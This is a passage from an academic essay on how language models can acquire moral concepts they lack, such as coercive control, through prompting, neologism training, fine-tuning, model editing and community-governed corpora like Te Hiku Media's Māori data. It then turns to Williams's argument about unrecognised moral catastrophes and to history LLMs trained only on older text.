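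A familiar word may also be hard to redefine. Kim and colleagues asked models how Korean words had been formed, for instance by blending or abbreviation, with and without a correct definition. The definition raised the commercial models' accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words from after their training cutoff, but by only 3.3 points for earlier words. They suggest that a model keeps its existing analysis of a word even when given the correct definition. Because the study tested word formation rather than moral meaning, it is only weak evidence that revising a model's concept of "coercive control" would be harder than introducing a new term.

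The method's main weakness is that somebody has to supply the definition. The woman with the visa problem can't, because she doesn't know the concept. A chatbot's operator could add the definition to every conversation, but 300 such concepts at 200 words each would add 60,000 words to each one. A glossary avoids this by fetching an entry only when it seems relevant.

Her message doesn't contain the words "coercive control", so the search has to match by meaning, and the glossary entries should include examples in the language people use about their own marriages. If the search found the right entry in 70% of suitable conversations and the model applied it correctly in 90% of those, the model would apply the right entry correctly in 63% of suitable conversations. The glossary also needs entries for jealousy, forgetfulness and ordinary quarrels. Without them, a model that used whatever entry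 it received would appear to recognise coercive control even though the search had selected the concept.

Even when a model receives a definition, it may abandon it later in the conversation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept facts listed at the start of a prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but over several turns of push-back the model still gave up the facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact. The researchers used false facts, which a model has good reason to abandon. But if the woman replied that her husband was only joking about the visa, the same weakness could lead the model to drop the subject without asking how often he made the joke.

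### Training one new word

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed neologism learning, which adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding, so that people can use the token to refer to a concept. The rest of the model stays as it was, so conversations without the new word are unaffected.

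Later that year Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. Each training example has a prompt *x* that contains the new word, such as a question followed by a request for "a ~short answer". It also has a chosen answer *y*c that shows the concept and a rejected answer *y*r that shows the model's usual behaviour. Let *g*(*y*) be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of an answer:

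*g*(*y*) = log *p*θ(*y*|*x*) − log *p*θ₀(*y*|*x*)

Here θ₀ stands for the model before training. The loss for one example is:

*L* = −log σ(β[*g*(*y*c) − *g*(*y*r)]) − log σ(β*g*(*y*c))

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The second falls as the chosen answer itself becomes more likely, which discourages training from widening the gap merely by making both answers improbable. (The paper prints a plus sign where the method it adapts subtracts the starting model's preference, apparently by mistake.)

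At the start, both gains are zero, and the loss is about 1.39. With β = 0.5, if training raises the chosen answer's log probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 2, the loss falls to about 0.44.

Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, using 2,100 examples for each. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The weakest result was 36%, for long answers. For flattery, another model rated answers from 1 to 10. The model's usual answers scored 1.6 and the training examples scored 8.5, while answers produced with the new word scored slightly higher than the examples.

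Whether training a word is worth the effort depends on the model. On five of the concepts, ten examples in the prompt closed only 46% of the gap for Gemma, while trained words closed almost all of it. But the same ten examples closed 96% of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much stronger models. In a separate experiment with Gemma, examples in the prompt worked better than a trained word for short answers (92% against 74%). They worked much worse for a concept that is hard to see in examples: answers that a stronger model would give a higher probability (28% against 67%). A trained word might also suit a moral concept that people in a community recognise but struggle to define.

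For the visa example, advisers would write good answers to hundreds of messages like the woman's and pair them with the model's usual answers about making it up to him. The operator would then add an instruction containing the new word to conversations about relationships. The wording of that instruction could matter. When Hewitt and colleagues trained words with a single phrasing, the words closed 101% of the gap with that phrasing but an average of 75% across several phrasings. Training with varied phrasings raised that average to 96%.

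In the published version, a model can read the new word but cannot write it, so it cannot give the woman the word. It could still write "coercive control" if the advisers' answers used that phrase. That public name is more useful to her than a token that exists only in one company's model.

The organisation can partly check what the word has come to mean by asking the model to describe it. Hewitt and colleagues had a stronger model summarise such descriptions, then put the summaries into the prompt in place of the new words. The summaries closed 83% of the gap on average. Single-word synonyms were less reliable. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Few people would guess that "lack" had this meaning, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 43 sentences to 16.

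All the concepts they tested concern the style or topic of an answer. In the visa example, a word might encode only the topic and make the model mention visas whenever a user is married to a foreigner. To prevent this, the training set would need messages about honest mistakes on visa forms, paired with chosen answers that do not suggest abuse.

### Fine-tuning on a small targeted set

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected text and does not depend on a word in the prompt. An early example is Solaiman and Dennison's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) says that the OpenAI researchers wanted to bring GPT-3's answers in American English into line with US and international human rights law. It praises the human involvement but warns that the process takes a lot of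 labour, time and money, and that its results depend on the values and experience of the people who write and judge the answers.

Their instructions to writers show how such a set can favour one way of speaking. Writers had to make each answer "encyclopedic", with no first person, personal experience, feelings or colloquialisms. This style may suit a chatbot's answers, but using it to teach the concept of coercive control would add examples in the formal language where the term is already common, and none in the everyday language of the woman's message. The organisation would do better to pair messages in ordinary language with answers that explain the pattern.

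More recent work often uses synthetic documents, which a language model writes as if what is being taught were already true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a set that includes news articles, textbook passages and scripts. For the models trained on one fact each, the researchers generated 10,000 documents and trained on each document once. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total, for a single false claim. That is tiny compared with the amount of text used in pretraining, but far more than a small charity could write by hand.

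Synthetic documents could use the revised concept in advice columns, forum posts and personal letters as well as legal writing. This method therefore seems the most promising of the four for getting a model to name the concept unprompted. But these experiments implanted factual claims, such as false ones about Roman concrete or cake baking, and their success may not carry over to a moral concept.

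The model that writes the documents may also have the old concept. If it associates coercive control with phone checks and jealousy, many of its stories will be about those, with a visa mentioned. Someone from the organisation would have to read them, and 10,000 documents at two minutes each would take over 330 hours. It is also difficult to make the documents look natural. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), the original model rated synthetic documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, and revising them made Claude 4 Sonnet more likely to judge them synthetic. It isn't clear how much this would matter for a true account of abuse, since the documents would not contradict anything else the model had learned.

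Narrow training can also bias a model towards the subject it was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning* found that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced this bias in the model's internal states, but also affected how well the model learned the implanted claim. A developer teaching the revised concept would face a similar choice between a model that misses threats about visas and one that finds them where there are none.

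### Editing stored associations

Researchers use model editing to try to change one thing a model has learned without retraining it. They usually write a fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*), for a subject, a relation and an object, and try to replace it with (*s*, *r*, *o*\*). For example, an edit might change the nationality a model associates with a person from "American" to "British". One well-known method, ROME, treats part of a middle layer as a store that returns facts about a subject, and adjusts it to return a different fact about the same subject.

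*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) extends this to concepts. It represents a concept as *C* = (*c*, *d*), where *c* is the name and *d* is the definition. An edit replaces the definition, giving *C*\* = (*c*, *d*\*). Researchers then check whether the edit also changes how the model treats instances of the concept. For example, after redefining "publisher", they check whether the model still calls Victoria University Press a publisher.

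*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tried ROME on these concepts and found that the model adopted a new definition but kept assigning the old instances to the concept. An edited model could therefore state the organisation's definition and still treat the husband's remark about the visa form as a bad mood. The visa case is slightly different, because the organisation wants new instances added to the concept, and the study tested whether old ones were removed. The study also found concepts harder to edit than facts, with both the edits and the model's general abilities deteriorating faster as edits accumulated. That is a bad sign for a model that has to take revisions from many communities.

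Even when an edit changes only a fact, models often fail to update what follows from it. If an edit changes who someone's mother is, the answer to who that person's grandmother is should usually change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of these ripple effects, and found that prominent editing methods often failed it. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reported that the edits themselves typically succeeded over 90% of the time, but that recent methods struggled to get more than half of the ripple effects right, even on the simplest RippleEdits task. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reported that performance falls as the number of steps between the edit and the question grows. The woman's question needs several steps, because the model has to treat the remark as a threat, connect it with the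 passport and the visit to her sister, classify the pattern as coercive control, and work out what she can safely do.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects* offers an explanation based on gradients. A fact's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that fact more probable. The more closely two facts' gradients align, as measured by cosine similarity, the more likely an edit to one fact is to affect the other. A dictionary definition of coercive control and a story about a visa form are very different texts, so their gradients may have little in common. The paper also examines transfer between languages. An organisation that edited the English definition would need to test messages in Urdu separately.

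Another technique was better at extending a change to related features. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) edited a model's representation of an ordinary thing to add a feature, such as being used for chopping wood. This raised the probabilities of correlated features much more than stating the new feature in the prompt did, and it hardly changed those of unrelated features. This is closer to what the organisation needs, though a tool's features are simpler than the moral consequences of a threat. All these editing results are at least two years old, and methods may have improved.

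### What can be desired and what can be implemented

The migrant women might agree on a concept that no developer can fully implement. *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning* (Grote and Huang, 2026) argues that conceptual engineering in this field often involves a tension between what is politically desirable and what a computer can implement. It discusses concepts that researchers use to build and judge models, such as fairness and interpretability, rather than the moral words a model learns. A revised concept has to be similar enough to the old one for people to accept it, and researchers must be able to turn it into something they can calculate or test.

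Their main example is intersectional fairness, the idea that a system should be fair to combinations of groups, such as Black Christian women, as well as to each group separately. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so there is soon too little data on each one for a statistical test. Looser requirements for small groups would lower the standard for people who are often already marginalised. Himmelreich and colleagues, whose proposal Grote and Huang discuss, would instead guarantee every group a minimum standard. This is easier to test but allows large differences above the minimum.

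Language models ease part of this tension because a prompt can define a concept in ordinary prose, such as "a partner's power over someone's right to stay", without turning it into an equation. The difficulty returns when the organisation tests whether the method worked. If it has 1,000 test stories and wants separate results for men and women across five kinds of visa and nine languages, it has 90 combinations with about 11 stories each. A model that recognises coercive control in 9 of 11 stories for one combination and 7 of 11 for another may be treating them equally well, since a difference that small could be due to chance.

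A test is still useful because it can spread a concept. Grote and Huang give the example of François Chollet, who redefined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition spread widely because of a benchmark that became the basis of a million-dollar prize. A public set of stories about visas could similarly give developers a reason to adopt the migrant women's concept, even if they never read its definition.

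Developers might then train for the test rather than the concept. Grote and Huang warn that when a simple measure becomes the target, it can displace the richer idea behind it. The law leaves terms such as "serious effect" fairly open so that courts can consider circumstances, but a test needs fixed answers. If the organisation required three explicit threats before it counted a case as coercive control, a model trained to pass would learn to overlook the control in a case where a husband mentioned the visa form only once because once was enough.

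## Corpora built and governed by communities

The migrant women's organisation could also build a corpus. Its members would collect accounts of marriages like theirs, label them by their own standards and decide who may train a model on them. For neglected languages, *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* recommends datasets governed by communities over simply adding more data. Gathering more data in the same way would continue a pattern the paper describes, in which institutions in rich countries take data from poorer ones, build models with it and sell the models back.

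Data sovereignty is a community's authority over how others collect, use and share data it creates or data about it. Māori organisations in New Zealand have put this into practice for their language, which lost many of its speakers in the first half of the twentieth century.

### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Te Hiku Media, a radio station and media company in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes. It opened in 1990 and kept recordings of its broadcasts, including interviews with elders who were native speakers. According to Te Hiku Media's own *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, and in 2014 the company launched a website where they could hear local speech.

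By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of audio. Staff began to transcribe interviews with elders and to tag and explain expressions peculiar to the region. Transcribing took so long that they decided to teach a computer to do it. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that the station worked with Dragonfly Data Science, a local company, and had a grant from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund.

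A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with correct text, and the quickest way to get these is to have people read known phrases aloud. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the station first explained its purpose to elders and recorded them, then ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"). In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person.

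The project led to Kaituhi, a website that transcribes Māori, and to a synthetic Māori voice. In 2019 the government put $13 million into the station's next project, a language platform called Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media*.

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe how the station's staff decide whether a new version of the recogniser is good enough. They start with the word error rate:

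WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words in the machine's transcript, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team moved to a newer design. Two or three language and data specialists also read the transcripts and can stop a release.

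The specialists stopped the release of one model that had a lower error rate than its predecessor. The team had built it to fix a fault that made text disappear when a second person began to speak. In the Far North, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. The spelling stays the same, and earlier versions had got it right. The new one sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The error-rate formula counts this as one wrong word and one extra word, the same as any other two errors, so the overall rate can still fall if the model improves elsewhere. The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense. The specialists would have accepted that error because either word was grammatical, but they would not release a model that misspelled words spoken with the five tribes' pronunciation.

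The team suspected the 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, since English words with an "h" sound, such as "happy", may have taught the model to write "h" whenever it heard one. They solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings, which contain a lot of regional variation, and over 500 hours of artificial data that switches between languages. Because they added both datasets together, the cause remains a guess. Still, people who knew the dialect had noticed a loss that did not show up in the error rate.

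### Guardianship instead of ownership

Te Hiku Media acts as guardian of the recordings and does not claim to own them. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori principle of guardianship. As guardian, the station manages the data and any tools made from it under Māori custom, respects the authority of the people it came from, and returns any benefit to them. Others can ask to use the data, but the station does not release it openly because, according to the licence, outsiders would gain more from an open release than Indigenous people, most of whom lack the resources to profit from open source technology.

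According to Gazibara in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, large technology companies tried to buy the rights after the station built its recogniser, but the station refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now its chief executive, said that people had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation, "and now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

Te Hiku Media's terms for Kaituhi also forbid using it to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this rule, a company could run Māori broadcasts through Kaituhi, train on the transcripts, and hardly need the archive. People who upload their own recordings remain the guardians of those recordings.

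Others have since adopted the licence. A New Zealand government lab uses it by default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. In *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), a talk published by Something for the People, Jones presented a recogniser with over 90% accuracy, which is close to the previous year's result, a 10% error rate. By 2026 several Māori organisations, including the station, were working on language technology, and they did not all choose the same terms.

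### Different terms for sharing

At the University of Waikato, a student and his supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, using about 2,200 sentences recorded by one expert speaker. Google paid for some of the work, with money that Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) describes as unsolicited and unrestricted. The article also reports that other tribes could adapt the voice to their own dialects. Keegan thinks Māori language and knowledge are too important to hand over to foreign companies. Accepting Google's money is consistent with that view, because a gift without conditions gives Google no rights to the recordings.

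The Māori Language Commission went further and worked with Google on a product. Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) reports that the app would pronounce the Māori names of towns and cities better. The Commission would be the first guardian of the word list, with a wider group to follow. This reaches people who would never look for a Māori tool, but the app has a single, generic New Zealand accent. In the same outlet's *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who has written a book on Indigenous AI governance, says that large companies reduce the dialects of Māori to one standard form. The trouble with "wh" suggests that even a team trying to prevent this can do it by accident.

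Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data and technology, has turned such concerns into 80 mandatory requirements for developers. The requirements sort data by three Māori concepts, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026). AI systems may use data that is *noa*, or unrestricted. Developers must consult the guardians of *tapu* data before using it. Data under *rāhui* is too sacred for any AI system and must stay offline. Taiuru says organisations often deny holding Māori data because they never labelled it as such, even when they hold DNA samples from Māori people.

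The CARE principles for Indigenous data ask for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A dataset can satisfy them and also be FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), as many researchers try to make their data, because FAIR permits restricted access. But CARE conflicts with open data, which anyone may download and reuse. If a recording of an elder explaining a burial custom is open, her people cannot refuse a use they find offensive, or even find out about it.

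First Nations in Canada have similar principles, called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Jeff Ward, who runs the Indigenous technology company Animikii, adds that sovereignty includes deciding what data to collect and how to structure it. He complains that Indigenous people have to force their data into "buckets" that others designed. Such categories can keep an experience out of the record, as a benefits form with no box for harassment can, however carefully someone protects the data afterwards.

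### Coverage and concepts

A speech recogniser can transcribe a word correctly without representing what it means, so Te Hiku Media's model improves the coverage of Māori, but this is different from closing a conceptual gap. *Kaitiakitanga* is an example. People often take it to mean conservation because of New Zealand's Resource Management Act 1991. Te Hiku Media uses it in a wider sense that includes duties to ancestors and descendants, and so covers recordings of their voices. A language model trained mainly on planning documents might define *kaitiakitanga* as care for the environment, and then fail to explain why a family objects when a company copies their grandfather's interview.

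Training a language model on transcripts of elders discussing their duties might help it learn a community's moral concepts. So might training it on the explanations of local expressions that the station's staff wrote before they built the recogniser, although they wrote these for people. Taiuru's three categories are also moral concepts, but they govern which data a developer may use, so a developer could follow them fully and still produce a model that has not learned what *tapu* means.

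To fill a conceptual gap, a corpus needs to record how people apply a concept and why. Researchers would then have to check whether the corpus changes how a model judges a new case.

### Explanations from Hindu and Chakma communities

Das, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, came closest to this in Bangladesh, where most people are Bengali Muslims. They recruited 11 Hindus and 11 members of the Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous group, and for a month in late 2024 asked them to share posts they found insensitive, especially ones that the majority or a platform's moderators had dismissed as harmless. The participants explained what was wrong with each post, drawing on scripture, rights documents and their own lives. This produced 132 examples with reasons, 53 from the Hindu group and 79 from the Chakma group.

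In one post, a Muslim mocked people guarding the idols in Hindu temples during unrest and offered to help anyone who wanted the idols broken. A participant replied by explaining why many believers need an image to worship while others do not. Someone who knows only that Islam forbids idols would lack this explanation, so the concept fits the unshared kind of gap.

The researchers put the examples and reasons in a searchable library. When a user submits a post, the system, Mod-Guide, retrieves the two most similar passages and gives them to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared. GPT-4 comments on the post in one of five roles: teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector.

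At least one of GPT-4's judgements changed when it had the library. It concerned a post about the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where Indigenous people have lived with military occupation, displacement and violence. A Bengali user had told people who wanted the army to leave the area that they did not know how little they knew. Without the library, GPT-4's answer was that the post was neither hurtful nor insensitive. With the library, its answer was that the post could seem dismissive or condescending to those who wanted the army to leave. An expert from the Indigenous community thought the second answer was more accurate.

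The library did not always help. Another post combined *upojati*, a term for Indigenous people that many of them find offensive, with a sexual obscenity about Indigenous women. With or without the library, GPT-4 flagged only *upojati*. The researchers suggest that it lacked context from the original image, or that it systematically overlooks Indigenous women's concerns. If the second explanation is right, a corpus can correct a model about ethnicity and still leave out women. Berenstain similarly criticized Fricker's analysis for leaving out race.

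It is hard to say how far these results would carry over to new posts. The researchers took their test questions from the same 132 examples, apparently without removing them from the library, so the search could return the post GPT-4 was judging along with an explanation of why it was insensitive. This setup tests whether GPT-4 can use an explanation, but a new insult might match nothing in the library. The tests also included no harmless posts, so they cannot show whether the system would also flag ordinary political opinions.

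The library made a statistically significant difference to GPT-4's wording, but almost any text added to a prompt would do that. The better evidence is the opinion of two experts, one from each community, who compared answers to ten posts. Another 15 people chose the most useful of the five roles. Indigenous and Bengali participants chose differently, but their choices do not show whether the library made the answers more useful.

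The communities also had less control than Te Hiku Media's tribes, so Mod-Guide is better described as a corpus they helped build than one they govern. None of the eight researchers was Chakma. The researchers designed the tool and translated everything participants wrote into Bengali, the majority's language.

### Corrections from people with ADHD

In another Delft bachelor's thesis, *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, Turgut (2025) proposes collecting explanations from users while they talk to a chatbot. Turgut argues that a button for reporting hermeneutical injustice would not work well, because people who suffer it may be unable to say what is wrong. They may still be able to tell that an answer does not match their own lives.

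Turgut's interface therefore uses questions to lead users from a general reaction to a specific fault. Users can mark the passage that bothers them, choose one or more types of inaccuracy or write in another, and then rewrite the passage or link to a better source. This avoids the problem Mockaitytė criticised, where people are forced to choose between two bad answers.

Eight people with ADHD tried both this interface and one modelled on current practice. Turgut reports that the new one drew more concrete and precise feedback. The study is small, and one of the two chatbot answers it used contained a deliberate, obvious mistake, which is easier to correct than a subtle one. Turgut also proposes a way to turn the corrections into training data, but the study does not test whether a model trained on them would describe ADHD any better.

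### Size, secrecy and labour

A corpus of 132 examples would have almost no effect in pretraining, where common usage outweighs rare usage, unless developers repeated it many times or gave it extra weight. Looking up examples during a conversation avoids this problem. Das and colleagues chose this method partly because communities can add to a library or revise it, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's parameters in ways that are hard to undo. The difficulty of undoing training also matters for Taiuru's framework, which allows people to withdraw their data from a system that is biased against Māori. Deleting a library entry takes effect immediately, but a model already trained on a recording doesn't change when the recording is removed from the training set.

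Withholding data also has a drawback, because the chatbots most people use will not learn from it. Erena Mikaere complains in RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) that large models already give untrue answers about the Māori world. She works on an encrypted storage service that gives the keys only to the group that stored the data. This protects sacred knowledge well, but it cannot correct those answers. Te Hiku Media's article acknowledges that fear of exploitation can also lead people to keep knowledge even from their own communities, so that nobody passes it on.

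Sorting data by type, as Taiuru does, seems better than applying one rule to all of it. A community may have good reason to keep a ceremony to itself, but it has much less reason to withhold a concept it wants outsiders to use. The migrant women's account of visa threats, for example, will help few people if police officers and chatbots never learn it. The women could publish definitions and invented examples while keeping the real cases private.

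Explaining missing concepts to a model also takes time and effort. Reading phrases for Kōrero Māori took only about seven minutes of speech per person, but participants in Mod-Guide had to find posts that insulted them, reread them and say why they hurt, and some dropped out within weeks. Turgut's interface requires several steps after every bad answer. If each correction took ten minutes, people with ADHD would spend nearly 1,700 hours making 10,000 of them, for the benefit of whichever company owned the chatbot. The Taiwanese participant who compared explaining asexuality to giving free lessons described a similar problem. Companies could pay contributors, or communities could employ specialists, as Te Hiku Media does. Te Hiku Media's licence also requires benefits to return to the people who supplied the data.

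### Machine-written text in small languages

Machine-written text can spoil a small language's sources much faster than a large one's. If a language has 1,000 web pages written by people and someone adds 4,000 bad machine translations, four in five of its pages are machine-written. In a language with a million pages, the same 4,000 would make up 0.4% of the total. Few readers may notice the mistakes, and a filter trained on larger languages may not detect them.

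Kaituhi could cause this kind of damage. At a 10% error rate, a transcript of 1,000 words contains about 100 mistakes, and a model trained on thousands of unchecked transcripts would learn some of them. The ban on using Kaituhi to build datasets therefore protects the language as well as the station's interests. Artificial data can also be useful, and Te Hiku Media used over 500 hours of it to help repair its recogniser. But its specialists check transcripts before adding them to a training set, and they review the results. A company that collects pages automatically cannot do this if nobody on its staff reads Māori.

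### Disagreement within a community

Giving a community control does not settle who speaks for it. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021), Taiuru criticises discussions of Māori data for ignoring traditional Māori models of property in favour of European ones, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku Media's. The Hindu expert who assessed Mod-Guide pointed out that some schools of Hinduism themselves reject idols. Most of the Hindu participants came from underprivileged castes, and Das and colleagues present this as a way to resist upper-caste readings of Hinduism. A different group of Hindus might have explained some of the posts differently.

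A library can store conflicting explanations and record who gave each one, whereas training a model on them tends to blend them. But Mod-Guide retrieves only two short passages for each post, so a third view may never reach the model. A better design would deliberately search for conflicting explanations and report the disagreement.

Disagreement is harder to handle when some members have power over others. Suppose respected elders govern an Urdu corpus about family life. They may explain *izzat* far better than any foreign company could, but still describe a husband's rules as protection for his family's standing. A woman who wants a name for what her husband is doing would then be marginalised twice, by the society that misunderstands her community and by the community's own account of her marriage. Women who have lived with controlling husbands would need a say in what goes into the corpus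 and a way to contribute without their families finding out.

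## Wrongs that no one has yet named

If nobody has a concept yet, a community cannot add it to a corpus, collect examples of it, or define it in a prompt. A language model could then help only by identifying the wrong on its own, and its success would depend on its evidence and starting assumptions.

### What moral labels cannot settle

Suppose a learner in 1973 has to work out how an employer can wrong a worker. Its only evidence is labels, meaning people's judgments that particular acts are wrong or acceptable. It is considering two accounts:

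- On the narrow account, an employer wrongs a worker if he steals from her, hits her or breaks her contract.
- On the broad account, he wrongs her if he does something to her that is no part of the job and that she would refuse if she could afford to leave.

Both accounts condemn an employer who keeps back wages, and both accept one who asks for a letter to be typed again. They disagree about one who keeps brushing against her while he reaches for papers. If nobody has labelled a case like that, the labels fit both accounts equally well. Bayes' rule says how far evidence should change the odds between them:

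P(broad | labels) / P(narrow | labels) = [P(labels | broad) / P(labels | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

The first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds do not change. A learner that starts with odds of nine to one in favor of the narrow account will still have those odds after a million labels. Philosophers say that the evidence underdetermines the choice.

The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some hypotheses over others, therefore determines which account it learns. Many learners are biased toward the simplest account that fits, but it isn't obvious whether the narrow or the broad account is simpler. The narrow one uses more familiar ideas, but it needs a list of reasons where the broad one needs only one.

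The labels can also be wrong. Many people in 1973 would have called the employer's behaviour harmless flirting. If labels are right 95% of the time, each "acceptable" label for this case multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow account by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Ten independent labels would multiply them by about 6 trillion. But ten raters who grew up with the same ideas may all make the same mistake, in which case their ten labels should count for little more than one. A learner that allows for this will avoid false certainty, but it still can't identify the mistaken labels.

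This limit applies to people as much as to models, but only when labels are the sole evidence. A learner that also reads about women who leave good jobs or fall ill has other evidence, though it would still need a principle that connects those facts with a wrong.

### Williams's argument that such wrongs exist

The limit matters because present labels may miss serious wrongs. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably guilty of a great wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. The harm has to be closer to death or slavery than to an insult.

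Williams begins with an inductive argument. Almost every past society oppressed people or fought needless wars, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. If today's values are correct, Williams's generation is the first to find them obvious, after hundreds of generations that were wrong about their own. He expects the first generation to get everything right to come from parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

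His other argument is disjunctive, meaning that it combines many separate ways a society can be wrong, such as about who counts morally, what harms them, how to punish, and what it owes to strangers. Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of 15 independent claims, such as that prisons are not a moral catastrophe. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so she should think it more likely than not that at least one is false.

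The 46% figure assumes that the claims are independent. The chance that all 15 are true would be 95% if a single error made them all false together, and 25% if no two could be false at once. Williams thinks the figure is lower than 46%, partly because some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But other mistakes would go together, since someone who underestimates what people owe to strangers could be wrong about both world poverty and the victims of foreign tyrants.

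Williams also considers two objections to his conclusion. Moral relativists deny that there is any standard by which a whole society could be wrong, and some philosophers hold that innocent mistakes are never wrongdoing. He replies that a sincere Nazi still lived a morally terrible life, but otherwise he writes for readers who already believe in objective moral facts. His inductive argument relies on history, and he admits that he is not a historian and is giving his own impression of it.

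Past societies silenced many of their victims. A society in which more people can vote, sue and publish should overlook fewer wrongs against those people. This weakens the induction from past societies to ours for wrongs against adults who can speak for themselves, but hardly at all for wrongs against animals or people not yet born.

Williams's argument is also better evidence for wrongs that most people fail to recognise than for wrongs nobody has named. His examples include abortion, meat, prisons and poverty. People already argue about all of these, so a learner has labels for them, but the labels conflict. His best example of an issue hardly anyone has considered, given in a footnote, is that each human brain may contain a second consciousness that takes orders from the first. If so, there would be some 300 million slaves in America whom nobody has tried to help. This possibility is too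 strange to support much. But Williams considers only catastrophes, and lesser wrongs that still lack a name could be much more common.

### Could old text have revealed sexual harassment?

Sexual harassment is a useful test case because we know what people later called it. If a language model were trained only on text from before 1974, its training data would not include the phrase in its current sense. The data might still include testimony that lacked only the label, such as complaints like Paulette Barnes's, resignations for "personal reasons" and remarks about dirty old men.

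In other cases, no testimony existed. By Karen Sauvigné's account, the women at Cornell had told nobody until Carmita Wood came to them, so no text from 1973 would have recorded their experiences. Relabelling old documents cannot supply this missing testimony, because somebody first has to ask people what happened and give them a reason to answer.

A wrong that no one reports can still show up in records. Suppose a large employer's personnel files show that 5% of women resign within a year of joining a department. Of the 40 women who have worked for one supervisor, 10 resigned within a year, when the expected number is two. Chance alone would produce a result that extreme only about once in 50,000 times. If men leave his department at the normal rate, something about it probably affects women in particular. A learner could find this pattern without a single complaint, but someone would have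 to talk to the ten women who left to find out whether the supervisor molests women, underpays them or gives them the worst shifts.

### Models whose text stops at a date

Researchers have recently begun to train language models only on old text, which makes this kind of question testable. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that a modern model can't take the place of these models because it has learned about later events, and no prompt can fully remove that knowledge. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Time Machine Experiments* that instructions to ignore later knowledge work especially badly when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. A chatbot that pretends to live in 1973 might avoid the phrase "sexual harassment" and still judge the professor by what it learned from later text.

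| Model | Parameters | Where its text ends | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B, from Zurich | 4 billion | Between 1913 and 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| Talkie | 13 billion | The end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens |

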